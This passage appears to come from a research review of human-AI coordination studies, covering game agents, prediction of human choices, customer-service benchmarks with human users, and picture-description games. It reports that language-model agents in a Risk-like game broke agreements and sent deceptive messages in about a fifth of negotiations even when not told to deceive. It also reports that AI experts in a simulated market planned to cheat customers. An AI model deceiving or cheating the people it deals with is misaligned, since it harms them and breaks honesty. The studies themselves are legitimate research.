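|---|---|---|
| Coordination Transformer | 38.3 | 63.5 |
| Varied partners (MEP) | 40.3 | 53.0 |
| Plain imitation of best-response agents | 26.2 | 51.0 |
| Partners with hidden preferences (HSP) | 41.1 | 40.5 |

The transformer did best with artificial partners and worst with people. Its lead over the next agent was about half a soup per round, and its score with people varied considerably, so the exact order is uncertain. But anyone choosing an agent from the first column would have picked the wrong one for working with people. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) notes that researchers rarely check whether rankings from artificial partners hold for people, and announces a study with 100 participants to do so.

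### Do language models already know the conventions?

The game agents began training with no knowledge of human conventions, whereas language models learn from human text, which describes many of them. Language models may also recognise focal points, which are options that stand out for reasons other than their payoff. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) traces this idea to the economist Thomas Schelling, who argued that people often coordinate by choosing such options. For example, two friends who lose each other in New York might both go to the same landmark. Hu and colleagues deliberately gave the levers no meaningful names so that agents could not use such cues. If the levers had meaningful names, a language model might well choose the same one as a person.

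Hanabi offers a partial test. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI* (2026) notes that players on the online platform publish and teach their conventions, so a language model's training data could include them. Dizdarević and colleagues gave DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, no special training and had it play with their stand-ins for human players. In the two-player game, it averaged 5.43 points when given only the state of the game and 9.91 when also given a description of the conventions.

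The model evidently did not make full use of the conventions until someone described them. Even then, it scored zero in at least half of its games, so it probably also had trouble with the game itself. In the three-player game, the description made almost no difference (14.38 points without it and 14.62 with it), but both scores were higher than those of any other agent without access to the full set of human games. Dizdarević and colleagues ran only 100 games with the model, and far stronger models have appeared since, so these results don't show what current models can do.

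A model that knew human conventions would still not know which ones its partner follows. Members of a board game club may never have seen the online community's system, and even players in that community mix and adapt its techniques. The two copies of Grok 3 in the maze experiment knew both ways of writing coordinates and still failed because neither said which it was using. A language model can at least ask its partner which convention it follows, which the agents in Overcooked and Hanabi could not do.

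## How far can human behaviour be predicted?

An agent can ask a person which convention she follows, but it still has to predict how she will act on it. "Unpredictable" can mean at least five things, each with its own remedy. The examples below concern the engineer who works with two coding agents.

| Source of difficulty | Example | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Random variation | She answers the same routine question differently on two mornings, for no reason anyone can find | Plans that work with either answer |
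| Differences between people | She reads every change, while her colleague approves them unread | Data about the individual |
| Hidden goals and knowledge | She delays a release because a customer has just phoned | Asking her |
| Systematic error | She always underestimates how long testing takes | A model of the error |
| Change in response to the machine | She stops checking the agents' work after a month without mistakes | Fresh data from people who work with the agents |

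An observer can't always tell these apart. The delayed release looks random to an agent that sees only the code, but anyone who had heard the phone call could have predicted it. People also differ from one another. *Human-agent coordination in a group formation game* describes human behaviour as "far from homogeneous" and warns that this makes it difficult to predict how a mixed group will behave as a whole.

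### One driver and one gap in traffic

The standard model of imperfect choice assumes that people usually pick the option they value more, but not always:

P(a) ∝ exp(βQ(a))

P(a) is the probability that a person takes action a, Q(a) is the action's value to her, and β measures how consistently she picks the better option. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and at a very high β she almost always chooses the best option. (This is not the β that De Marzo and colleagues used for a model's tendency to follow the majority, although the two formulas are closely related.)

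Suppose an automated car wants to merge in front of a driver who values yielding at 1 and not yielding at 0. The probability that she yields is

P(yield) = e^β / (e^β + 1)

The car gains 1 if it merges and she yields, loses 10 if it merges and she doesn't, and gets 0 if it waits. If p is the probability that she yields, merging earns p − 10(1 − p) on average, which is better than waiting only when p is above 10/11, or about 91%.

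| β | Chance that she yields | Average result of merging |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | −1.96 |
| 2 | 88% | −0.31 |
| 3 | 95% | +0.48 |

The car should merge only if β, which measures the driver's consistency, is above about 2.3, so it can make the wrong decision even if it knows exactly what the driver wants. If it assumes a β of 3 when the true value is 1, it merges and loses 1.96 on average. The opposite mistake makes it wait and miss an average gain of 0.48. With these payoffs, overestimating the driver's consistency loses about four times as much as underestimating it.

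Now suppose half of all drivers have a β of 1 and the other half a β of 3. On average they yield 84% of the time, so a car that can't tell them apart should always wait. If it could recognise the consistent drivers, perhaps by how early they brake, it could merge only in front of them and gain 0.24 per encounter. This would remove the uncertainty that came from differences between drivers, though each driver would be just as random as before.

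A mistake about the driver's goal causes larger prediction errors. A driver rushing to hospital may assign a value of 1 to not yielding and 0 to yielding. With a β of 3, she yields only 5% of the time, and the car's prediction gets worse as she becomes more consistent.

Systematic errors don't fit the formula either. The formula treats failures as random slips, but a driver who never checks her blind spot fails to yield in the same situation every time. A car that relies on the formula may infer that she doesn't care much about yielding. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, cite earlier work in which repeated errors led to wrong inferences by methods that assumed random noise.

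### Can an agent tell a goal from a mistake?

In the formula, β and Q matter only through their product, so a driver with a β of 3 who values yielding at 1 yields exactly as often as a driver with a β of 1 who values it at 3. The first driver cares less about yielding but chooses more consistently, and watching the two at this junction can't reveal that difference.

Armstrong and Mindermann proved a much more general version of this result. They describe a person by a reward function, which states what she wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and contains all her biases. They assume that an observer already knows what she would do in every situation. Even then, for any reward function there is some planner that produces exactly her behaviour. Suppose the engineer switches off a failing test. All the following explanations fit, and each could be extended to cover everything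 else she does:

- She wants a working program and mistakenly thinks the test is out of date.
- She wants exactly what she does at every moment and makes no mistakes.
- She wants the opposite of everything she does and always picks the worst option.
- She has no goals and follows a fixed list of actions.

Scientists often prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the reward function and planner together. The last three explanations are among the simplest, because they need little more than a record of her behaviour. They argue that a realistic account has to be longer because it must also specify her biases in detail, such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This part of the argument is informal, but they also show that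 any realistic account has a mirror image of about the same length, with both the goals and the planner reversed. Preferring simplicity therefore can't even rule out that she wants the opposite of what she seems to want.

An observer has to add assumptions about what people want or how they make mistakes, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. They point out that people often agree about each other's goals and errors, so people must already share some of these assumptions. In the driving example, assuming that the driver values yielding at 1 is enough to recover her β, which must be about 3 if she yields 95% of the time. If that assumption is wrong, the estimate of β will be wrong too, and more observations of the same kind won't correct it.

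Asking people what they want helps only if their answers reflect their goals. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people describe their values differently depending on the order of the questions. Still, asking directly in a shared language brings in many of the assumptions that people use with each other.

The limit matters less for coordination than for acting on someone's behalf. The merging car has to predict how likely the driver is to yield, and it can learn this from experience without identifying her reasons. A coding agent that takes over the engineer's work has to work out why she switched off the test, because if that was a mistake, the agent shouldn't repeat it. Knowing people's goals also helps to predict what they will do in new situations, where an agent has no past behaviour to go on.

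### How well do models predict people?

Centaur is the broadest attempt so far to predict human choices. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, built it by further training Meta's Llama 3.1 70B language model on Psych-101, a dataset of more than 10 million choices made by about 60,000 people in 160 psychological experiments. The researchers wrote out each person's session as text, including the instructions, and trained the model to predict only the person's responses.

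They measured the average negative log-likelihood, which is the average of −ln(p) over all choices, where p is the probability the model gave to the choice the person actually made. The table converts their results into typical probabilities, so higher is better. Because the number of options varies between experiments, only comparisons within a column are meaningful.

| Model | New people, familiar experiments | Familiar task with a new story | Task with a third option added | Logical reasoning |
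|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centaur | 64% | 60% | 66% | 19% |
| Llama without the extra training | 56% | 53% | 54% | 15% |
| Psychologists' model for that kind of task | 57% | 54% | 38% | none |

Even a perfect model can't predict random variation, so a score of 64% may be better than it looks. If someone picks one option 80% of the time and the other 20%, with no further pattern, a model given these exact odds scores only 61% on this measure. Researchers call the best achievable score the noise ceiling.

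Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, looked for this ceiling by training 14 much smaller models on the same data. Model size made little difference when predicting new people in experiments included in the training data. Eight closely matched models with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters scored 58% to 60% on the converted measure, as did Oh and Gobet's reproduction of the 70-billion-parameter Centaur. Each doubling of the training data also brought a smaller gain than the last. Much of the behaviour that the models failed to predict may therefore be random, at least given the information available to them.

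The models are given very little information about the people they predict. Psych-101 leaves out many relevant details, such as age, personality and income, and its participants come mostly from rich Western countries. Some of the apparent randomness could be differences between people that better data would explain. Oh and Gobet add that their training method may miss patterns in the data.

The same eight models showed no such ceiling on 18 experiments outside the training data. They scored between 36% and 45%, and the larger ones did clearly better. Only three of all 14 models predicted people better than the study's best ordinary language model, which had no training on human choices. These results are more relevant to a mixed team, because its work is unlikely to resemble a familiar psychology experiment.

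Critics doubt that Centaur understands the experiments. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* (2025) argues that it may predict choices without using information about the task. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested this on the four tasks that Centaur predicted best. They deleted the instructions, or replaced them with an order always to answer "J". In both cases, Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the psychologists' models on all four tasks. When they left only the sequence of past choices, Centaur still outperformed those models on two tasks. It predicted best with the original text, so it made some use of the information they had removed.

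Oh and Gobet repeated this kind of test with their own models on 27 experiments. They kept the layout of the text and people's past choices but hid what people had seen and what feedback they had received. This removed 75.7% of what the models had learned and made their predictions worse than chance. These models evidently use the content of a task, but the result doesn't show that Centaur does so on the four tasks Liu and Ding examined.

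People have habits, so a partner's past choices can help predict their next ones. Relying on past choices becomes a fault when the task changes. If an engineer's manager announces that from today nobody may merge code without a review, the engineer will change her behaviour at once, but a model that doesn't account for instructions will keep predicting her old habit.

### Predicting one choice or a whole sequence

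Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, found a different weakness in Centaur by letting it make a series of choices by itself. In one task, a player chooses repeatedly between two options. One gives a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%, and the odds swap after 50 rounds. If a player switches only once in 100 rounds, a program that always predicts a repeat of the player's last choice is right 98 times out of 99, but the same program would never switch if it had to play by itself.

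Centaur had a milder form of this problem. It predicted each next choice better than Llama did, but when it played alone, it adapted only weakly to the swap, and in some runs not at all. Llama's own play was closer to the expected pattern. The comparison data for this task came from a simple learning program, not from people. In a second task, which used human data, Centaur did not show people's tendency to explore more when they have more rounds left to benefit from what they learn.

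Binz and colleagues had reported a better result on that second task. In their simulations, Centaur earned about as much as people and explored to a similar degree. Both teams may be right, because they measured different features of its play. A model can match people's average results without reproducing how they respond to a change in the task.

An agent that only has to react to a partner's next move can manage with one-step predictions that it corrects after every move. These are not enough for planning ten steps ahead, because each error changes the situation that the next prediction starts from. Errors build up in the same way when language models play the part of people in tests, which makes these simulated users less realistic.

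Other critics object to calling Centaur a model of the mind. Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, describes it as a step towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition, and *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues that similar outputs don't show that a similar process produced them. Neither objection matters much to an agent that needs only a reliable prediction, but a model that predicts well for the wrong reasons is more likely to fail in an unfamiliar setting, as many of the smaller models did.

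Language models that work as agents may predict people even less accurately than Centaur does. Oh and Gobet cite a 2026 study by Binz and others in which post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into an assistant, made models behave less like people. They also cite research on 90,000 decisions in 2,400 simple games, in which the depth of people's strategic reasoning varied with context more than fixed theories allow. An agent's estimate of a person's β in one setting may therefore not hold in another.

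### How people react to a prediction about themselves

Even an accurate model can become wrong once people know about it. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) tested this with 1,305 people, using a version of a philosophical puzzle called Newcomb's paradox. Box A always contained $1, and Box B contained either $3 or nothing. Participants could take both boxes or only Box B. Naito and Shirado told them that an AI had already predicted their choice, and that Box B contained $3 only if the AI had predicted they would take Box B alone. Participants saw no prediction before choosing, and no AI had made one.

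Taking both boxes always earned $1 more, because the contents of Box B were already fixed. But in the first two studies, 41% to 45% of people who had heard about an AI prediction gave up the sure dollar and took only Box B, compared with 15% to 26% when a random device had supposedly filled it. Giving up the dollar cost people 10.7% of their average earnings if Box B was full and 42.9% if it was empty. Naito and Shirado don't call the choice irrational, because a person who treats her own decision as evidence of what the AI predicted has a reason to take only Box B.

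A partner model based on how people behaved with the random device would therefore have been badly wrong about similar people facing a supposed predictor. The difference was nearly 30 percentage points in the larger of the two studies. But the reaction was quite regular across three separate groups, which gave up the dollar at rates of 41%, 42% and 45%, so a model based on people who had heard about the prediction would have estimated the average well.

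People also react this way to predictions by humans. In a third study, which used everyday scenarios such as a job interview, people made the equivalent choice in 10.6% of cases without a prediction, 26.7% with an AI prediction and 36.6% with a human expert's prediction.

In the last study, 201 people made the choice five times and saw the supposed prediction after each round. For half of them, the system always predicted that they would take both boxes, and for the other half, that they would take only Box B. In the first group, more and more people took both boxes, while the second group's choices stayed about the same. The predictions never changed, but overall accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2% because people adapted to the system. A developer who looked only at the accuracy figures might have thought that the system was learning about people.

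### Do people keep their agreements?

People can also make themselves easier to predict by saying what they will do and then doing it. *Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often people do this in a strategy game based on Risk. Four players compete for territory, each with a secret objective, and negotiate in private. They can promise to send troops or not to attack each other, but nothing forces them to keep a promise. Forty students and staff from one university played 82 games, with one person facing three AI agents in each. AI agents then replaced the people in games with the same starting positions.

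People kept 65.4% of their agreements. The reference agents, a mix of six language models, kept 70.2%, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.43). Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 77.7%, significantly more than people did. The test against the mixed group doesn't support the general claim in O'Neill and colleagues' summary that people are "significantly less reliable partners" than AI agents. It also doesn't show that people and agents are equally reliable, since 82 games may be too few to detect a moderate difference.

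None of these rates would be high enough for the merging car, which needs 91%. But the game rewards betrayal, so low rates don't show that people break their word to colleagues who share their aim. People won 41.5% of their games, while the reference agents won 22.0% from the same positions, so breaking some agreements may have been good play.

How reliably the agents kept agreements also depended on their instructions. When O'Neill and colleagues told agents to deceive others where necessary, the share of agreements they kept fell from 70.6% to 62.2% in a larger set of games, while their win rate rose from 22.2% to 32.7%. Judging by their private reasoning, the reference agents sent deceptive messages in about a fifth of their negotiations even without that instruction.

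An agent could easily learn to anticipate some human habits in the game. People promised troops about one-sixth as often per deal as the reference agents did, and their deals contained fewer separate agreements (1.5 on average, compared with 2.3).

Norms make people more predictable in other settings too. In *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments*, Suri and Watts (2011) had groups of 24 people decide how much to contribute to a benefit they shared with their neighbours in a network. Average contributions did not differ significantly across five very different networks. When Suri and Watts added artificial players who contributed everything or nothing, people generally behaved as conditional cooperators, giving more when others gave more and less when others gave less.

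People can also repair a misunderstanding once they notice it. The engineer can ask what an agent meant, and the Overcooked players learned to work around the agents' fixed habits. But repair depends on reaching the right people. In *Does communication help people coordinate?*, 20 people tried to agree on one option while seeing only their neighbours' choices. Agreement was significantly more likely when they could message the whole group, but not when they could message only their neighbours.

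### When some randomness helps

Random behaviour can improve coordination. *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments* (Shirado and Christakis, 2017) studied networks of 20 players. Each player chose one of three colours and could see only their neighbours' colours. The group had five minutes to ensure that no two neighbours had the same colour.

Groups often got stuck even though everyone was choosing sensibly. Suppose that, in a smaller version with two colours, four people in a row have chosen green, orange, orange, green. The two in the middle clash, but if either of them switches, she clashes with her other neighbour instead, so neither has a reason to switch. If the third person switches to green anyway, the clash moves to the end of the row, where the fourth person can remove it by switching to orange.

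Shirado and Christakis replaced three of the 20 people with simple programs, or bots. The bots normally chose whichever colour reduced clashes with their neighbours, but in some groups they picked a colour at random 10% or 30% of the time. Their positions in the network also varied between groups. When the bots had 10% randomness and the best-connected positions, the median time to a solution was 103.1 seconds, versus 232.4 seconds for all-human groups. Seventeen of these 20 groups finished in time, compared with 20 of 30 all-human groups.

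None of the other eight combinations of randomness and position made a significant difference. Bots in central positions that never acted randomly made the people around them act less randomly too, and the groups stayed stuck for longer. Bots that acted randomly 30% of the time unsettled the whole network. The successful bots also helped people who had no direct link to them, because the bots' neighbours changed how they played with others.

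One success in nine comparisons is a reason for some caution. If the bots had no effect, a result this strong (p = 0.015) would still appear in at least one of nine independent tests about one time in eight. But a further experiment with 340 people, who knew they were playing with bots, produced similar solution times.

In a later study, *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups* (2020), Shirado and Christakis had 1,024 people in 64 networks play a game in which they could contribute to a shared benefit. When bots intervened in people's choice of partners, the cooperation rate rose from 60.4% to 79.4% by the end of the game. The bots used only local information and needed no detailed model of any individual.

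## How much do results change when a person takes part?

An agent working with a person has to do more than predict her, because she may also control something that the agent can't reach. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) presents a test of this problem, set on a telephone company's support line. A customer's mobile data or picture messages have stopped working. The agent can look up her account and change it, for example by switching on roaming, but only she can see the phone's status bar or turn off airplane mode. The two exchange text messages, and the agent succeeds if the phone works at the end.

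Barres and colleagues also ran the test with the agent controlling all the tools. Success was 18 percentage points lower for GPT-4.1 and 25 points lower for o4-mini when they had to guide a customer instead. With a customer, GPT-4.1 solved 34% of the 114 tasks, o4-mini 42% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 49%. These scores are out of date, since all three models are from the first half of 2025 and much stronger ones have followed.

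No people took part in the test. GPT-4.1 played the customer, so when GPT-4.1 was also the agent, two copies of the same model were working together. Human unpredictability therefore can't have caused any of the pair's 18-point drop. The drop resembles the losses in the maze and coding experiments, where agents did worse when they had to share a task.

The drop also reflects differences in the information agents had, not just divided control. An agent with all the tools received a written summary of the problem and the conditions for success, whereas an agent with a customer had to find out from the customer what was wrong. In a third version, the agent had to guide the customer but knew the correct steps in advance. Both models did better in this version than when they had to work out the steps themselves, so some failures came from poor diagnosis. On tasks that needed more than seven actions,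 success with a customer was close to zero. The advantage of working alone also shrank on long tasks, from 30 or 40 points to under 20.

The simulated customer caused some of the failures. People checked 50 telephone conversations and found that it made a mistake in 16% of them, and in 6% the mistake made the task impossible. In a similar test about airline bookings, where the simulated customer had no tools and only written instructions guided it, it made mistakes in 47% of conversations.

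### Replacing the simulated customer with people

The airline conversations come from an older test called τ-bench, which has 165 tasks about flights and online shopping. The agent has to follow company rules while it changes a booking or arranges a return, and the customer only supplies information. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customers. They collected three conversations per task with GPT-5.2 as the agent, then ran the same agent on the same tasks with 31 models as customers.

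The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It did better with most general-purpose models playing the customer, reaching 77.8% with the easiest simulated customers. It did worse with four models specially trained to imitate users or sound human than it did with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' trouble following the role instructions, not to greater realism.

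The table compares how people and GPT-4o wrote as customers.

| Share of the customer's messages that | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| had three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| contained a polite expression | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| expressed uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| suggested a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

In one task, a customer wanted to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name and postcode, the human customer typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o, playing the same customer, replied in full sentences and volunteered that it did not have the order number. It finished in three turns and the person in eight. In another task, the agent opened the wrong reservation. The person repeated "Wrong reservation", whereas GPT-4o apologised and proposed adding bags to a different booking.

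Much of this human behaviour is easy to anticipate. A developer who has read a few dozen conversations will expect customers to write in fragments and leave out details until someone asks. An agent that fails because of these habits has had the wrong training, like the Overcooked agents that had trained only with copies of themselves.

Making simulated customers more realistic is hard. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and show frustration after errors. It became less polite, but it expressed uncertainty too often and showed even less emotion than before. Its overall similarity to people, on a scale from 0 to 100, fell from 70.9 to 64.6. More capable models were not reliably better at playing customers.

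### Did the customer get what she wanted?

The success rates above come from an automatic score, which checks whether the shop's or airline's database matches one expected result after the conversation. Zhou and colleagues also asked the participants whether the agent had completed their task. Participants judged the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the score counted as failures, and considered the task failed or only partly done in 33% of those it counted as successes. The score therefore hardly helps to predict what participants thought.

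The customer's judgement and the test's score could each be wrong. A customer can't see the database, so she may leave satisfied even though the agent ordered the wrong item. An acceptable solution may be scored as a failure because the test's designers did not think of it. An agent that correctly refuses a request because of company policy gets full marks, even though the customer doesn't get what she came for.

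Having a language model rate the conversations doesn't solve this problem. GPT-5.1 rated the agent as far more human-like than participants did, by more than half the scale, and overestimated how willing they would be to use it again. It rated task completion slightly lower than they did.

### Which people?

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) had people from four countries act as customers in 18 of the shopping tasks, with GPT-4o as the agent. To choose the tasks, they ran every shopping task five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer, then picked three tasks at each level of success, from zero successes to five. The agent succeeded 45.2% of the time with participants from the United States.

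That figure is only about five points below the average success rate with simulated customers on the same 18 tasks. That average was exactly 50% because of how Seshadri and colleagues chose the tasks, which were harder than most. On the full set of shopping tasks, GPT-4o achieved 67.8% with simulated customers.

This small difference is the net result of larger errors in opposite directions. With people, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks it had never solved with a simulated customer, but only 39.0% of the time on tasks it had solved in three of five simulated runs. Chance may explain part of the first result, because an agent that solves a task 20% of the time will still fail five times in a row in about a third of cases. Chance is less likely to explain the second. The average success rate for all shopping tasks was above 60%, so tasks picked for a 60% rate should, if anything,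 do slightly better when repeated. However, there were only three tasks at each level of simulated success.

The agent's success also depended on who the customer was. The table shows success rates for two groups in the United States: White speakers of Standard American English and Black speakers of African American Vernacular English.

| Age | Standard American English | African American Vernacular English |
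|---|---|---|
| 18–34 | 49.2% | 41.0% |
| 35–54 | 52.2% | 39.9% |
| 55 and over | 52.1% | 33.4% |
| All | 50.6% | 39.4% |

The overall difference remained significant after Seshadri and colleagues adjusted for age, education and experience with AI. They identified both groups by self-reported race and dialect together, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference comes from language. The oldest group of African American Vernacular English speakers had only 22 members. Among people aged 18 to 34, success rates were 46.2% in India, 43.5% in Kenya and 43.7% in Nigeria, and did not differ significantly between countries.

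These differences between people are not random, so data from each group could help. The same agent's score on the full set of shopping tasks also depended on which model simulated the customer. It was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5.

### What role-play leaves out

Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with human customers and 45 with simulated ones. They blamed the customer for 62.2% of the failures with humans, compared with 40.0% of those with simulated customers. The human errors included misunderstandings and following only part of the task instructions.

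This probably overstates how often real customers cause failures. A customer who wants a refund is unlikely to forget to ask for it, whereas a participant working through a list of invented requests can easily miss one. But real customers may be angrier, more distracted or less clear about what they want. Zhou and colleagues also kept only conversations in which another model, GPT-5, judged that the participant had played the role well enough. That excluded careless participants and probably raised the success rate with people.

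Each study used a single agent with people, so neither shows whether a better agent would lose less performance. The 63.6% and 45.2% can't be compared directly because the agents and tasks differed. Zhou and colleagues repeated part of their test with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the agent and five simulated customers. The simulated customers ranked largely the same, but no people talked to that agent.

### The same task for people, AI systems and both

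None of these tests has a human employee on the support line, so none includes a pair of humans. Two experiments from 2026 compared human, AI and mixed pairs on a classic psychology task in which one player describes a picture and the other has to find it.

*LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (Jones, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with tangrams, which are ambiguous figures made from simple geometric shapes. The researchers paired 109 students with each other or with GPT-5, without telling them which, and also paired GPT-5 with a copy of itself. Each pair played 50 turns with the same ten figures, swapping roles after every turn. Both players saw the correct answer on each turn. The table compares the first ten turns with the last ten.

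| Pair | Correct at the start | Correct at the end | Words per description, start | Words per description, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% | 93% | 20 | 6 |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% | 99% | 58 | 56 |
| A person and GPT-5 | 54% | about 70% | between the other two | about 30 |

By the end, AI pairs did slightly better than human pairs and far better than mixed pairs, which is consistent with the claim that AI systems coordinate better with each other than with people. But the AI pairs started out no better than the mixed ones. Two copies of GPT-5 did not understand each other's descriptions at first and learned to within a few rounds, while the mixed pairs mostly did not learn to understand each other.

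People usually compared a figure to something familiar, such as an ice skater, and soon needed only a couple of words. GPT-5 described the shapes and their positions. When people in mixed pairs proposed a short name, GPT-5 often didn't adopt it. *Implicit vs. Explicit Prompting Strategies for LVLMs in Referential Communication* (2026) reports a similar imbalance in a puzzle task, where people adopted GPT-4.1's expressions more often than it adopted theirs.

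Jones and colleagues then tested whether this difference in style was the cause. They told GPT-5 to use comparisons, keep its descriptions very short and shorten them over time. Its messages became as short as those in human pairs, and accuracy improved a little, but human pairs still did much better. Two copies of GPT-5 with the same instructions again did very well, although the researchers had used such games to develop the instructions. So style apparently doesn't explain the gap. Jones and colleagues suggest that partners also need to interpret the pictures in a similar way, as two people or two copies of a model do, but a person and a model may not.

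Two students who had never met got 93% right, so this experiment gives little support to the idea that human behaviour is too erratic to coordinate with. People's attitudes to machines are also unlikely to be the main cause. In the second experiment, 59% of the people whose partner had the new instructions thought they were playing with a person, yet these pairs still fell behind.

### When AI pairs get worse

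Zeng, Li and colleagues found the opposite result for AI pairs in *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (2026). Players had to match 12 pictures of baskets in the right order over four rounds, with the same player giving the descriptions throughout. They could talk as much as they liked. The AI was GPT-5.2 with reasoning switched off.

Human pairs improved from 80% accuracy to over 90%. AI pairs started higher, at 92%, but fell to 77% by the fourth round. When GPT-5.2 described baskets to a person, accuracy began at 85% and dropped by about 15 points per round. When the person gave the descriptions, first-round accuracy was the lowest of all pairings and didn't improve, although these pairs exchanged the most words.

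Some of these errors had nothing to do with the partner. In later rounds, GPT-5.2 occasionally described the baskets in the wrong order, which would confuse anyone. It also added new details to descriptions that had already worked. People sometimes asked it to clarify, got no useful answer and stopped asking.

Different reasoning settings may explain why the two experiments disagree about AI pairs. Jones and colleagues let GPT-5 reason briefly. When Zeng and colleagues turned reasoning on, AI pairs ended the fourth round with 92% to 100% accuracy and no steady decline, but this is only weak evidence because they ran just one or two pairs at each setting. Because accuracy did not rise steadily, they conclude that the pairs showed no sign of building common ground, but pairs that start above 90% have little room to improve. The experiments also differed in the pictures, the feedback and whether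 players swapped roles.

Zeng and colleagues also paired GPT-5.2 with models from other companies. With Gemini 3 Pro, accuracy fell to 50% by the last round, whichever model gave the descriptions. With Claude Opus 4.5, it ended at 8% or 63%, depending on which model gave them. An AI partner from another company can evidently hurt accuracy as much as a human partner can. But these results also come from one or two runs, and nobody tested two copies of Gemini or Claude together, so those models may just have been bad at recognising baskets.

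*Humans Introduce, Models Elaborate* (2026) extends the three-way design to story writing, which has no correct answer to score. Two authors take turns writing the story.

### A market where someone can cheat

In the picture games, both players want the same thing. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) compares the three combinations in a market where experts can cheat their customers. Each customer has a problem that is equally likely to be big or small, and only the expert knows which. The customer gains 10 minus the price if an expert solves the problem, and gets 1.6 if she stays away. A cheap treatment costs the expert 2 but fixes only small problems, while an expensive one costs 6 and fixes both.

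Suppose the customer expects the expert to provide the cheap treatment every time and charge the higher of his two prices, *p*. Her average result is then

½(10 − *p*) + ½(−*p*) = 5 − *p*

This is better than staying away only if *p* is below 3.4. Prices are whole numbers, so trade requires either a price of 3 or less or some trust.

When language models played both sides, no trades succeeded unless the rules made experts liable for solving the problem. The AI experts set high prices and planned to cheat, and the AI customers declined to trade. Human markets were much more efficient because human experts were often more honest than purely self-interested people would be, and customers trusted them. Markets with human customers and AI experts were also generally less efficient than all-human markets, although the AI experts earned more than human experts.

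AI pairs can do worse than human pairs when each side can gain from cheating. But the result depends on the goals people give the models. The AI experts cheated less when Erlei told them to consider others' interests.

### Do people cooperate less with a machine?

Human customers in these markets were less willing to approach AI experts when nobody was liable for a bad result. This may have been reasonable caution rather than prejudice, since the AI experts did intend to cheat. Erlei also cites a 2024 study by Dvorak and others, in which people playing two-player games were less generous and cooperative on every measure when they knew the other player was GPT. Researchers call the general pattern a "machine penalty".

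To separate an attitude from a reasonable response to bad behaviour, an experiment has to change what people believe about a partner while keeping the partner's behaviour the same. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026) did this with 236 people. Groups of three people and one simple program played ten rounds. Each round, every player received 100 tokens and decided how many to put into a shared account. The experimenters multiplied the total by 1.5 and divided it equally among the four players. Each token contributed therefore earned the group 1.5 tokens but returned only 0.375 to the contributor, so a player always earned more by keeping it.

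Some participants read that the fourth player was human and others that it was an AI. In both cases, the player followed one of three fixed rules: give everything, give nothing, or match the group's previous average. The label made no detectable difference, and a statistical test ruled out an effect larger than 5 tokens either way. People responded mainly to how much the group had contributed in the previous round.

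Participants saw only the group's total, not what each player gave. Mutzner and colleagues suggest that this explains the difference from earlier studies, most of which used two players. Someone who can't tell what the machine did has little reason to react to its label. About a fifth of participants doubted the description of their group, but excluding them did not change the result. The programs also couldn't talk, so the finding is weak evidence about teams in which people exchange messages with an agent all day.

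People work differently with an AI partner than with a human one, even when they are willing to cooperate. In a field experiment with pairs, *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025) found that people with an AI partner sent 56% more messages than those with a human partner, and more of these messages concerned the task. They also made 73% fewer direct edits to the text and left slightly more of the work to their partner. An agent that learned teamwork from human pairs would therefore wrongly predict how a person would work with it.

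### Separating the causes

A mixed team's lower score can have at least four causes. An experiment could separate them by starting with one agent that does everything and then changing one thing at a time:

- To measure the effect of divided control, give half the tools to a copy of the agent. τ²-bench comes closest to this step and found a loss of 18 to 25 points, part of which came from missing information.
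- To measure the effect of missing common ground, replace the copy with an equally skilled agent that learned different conventions. The pairs of models from different companies lost a lot here, but nobody had checked that they were equally skilled.
- To measure human variation, replace that agent with people who have the same skill and information. The customer-service tests found losses of up to 14 points compared with simulated customers, but the people in them also wrote differently and made mistakes with their instructions.
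- To measure people's attitudes, tell some of them that their partner is an AI and change nothing else. The effect was too small to detect in groups that saw only totals, though two-player games have often shown one.

The first two losses can occur with no person present, so a low score for a mixed team is not evidence of human unpredictability. Experiments are furthest from measuring purely random behaviour. Measuring it would require the same person to repeat the same task under the same conditions, but her earlier attempts would affect the later ones.

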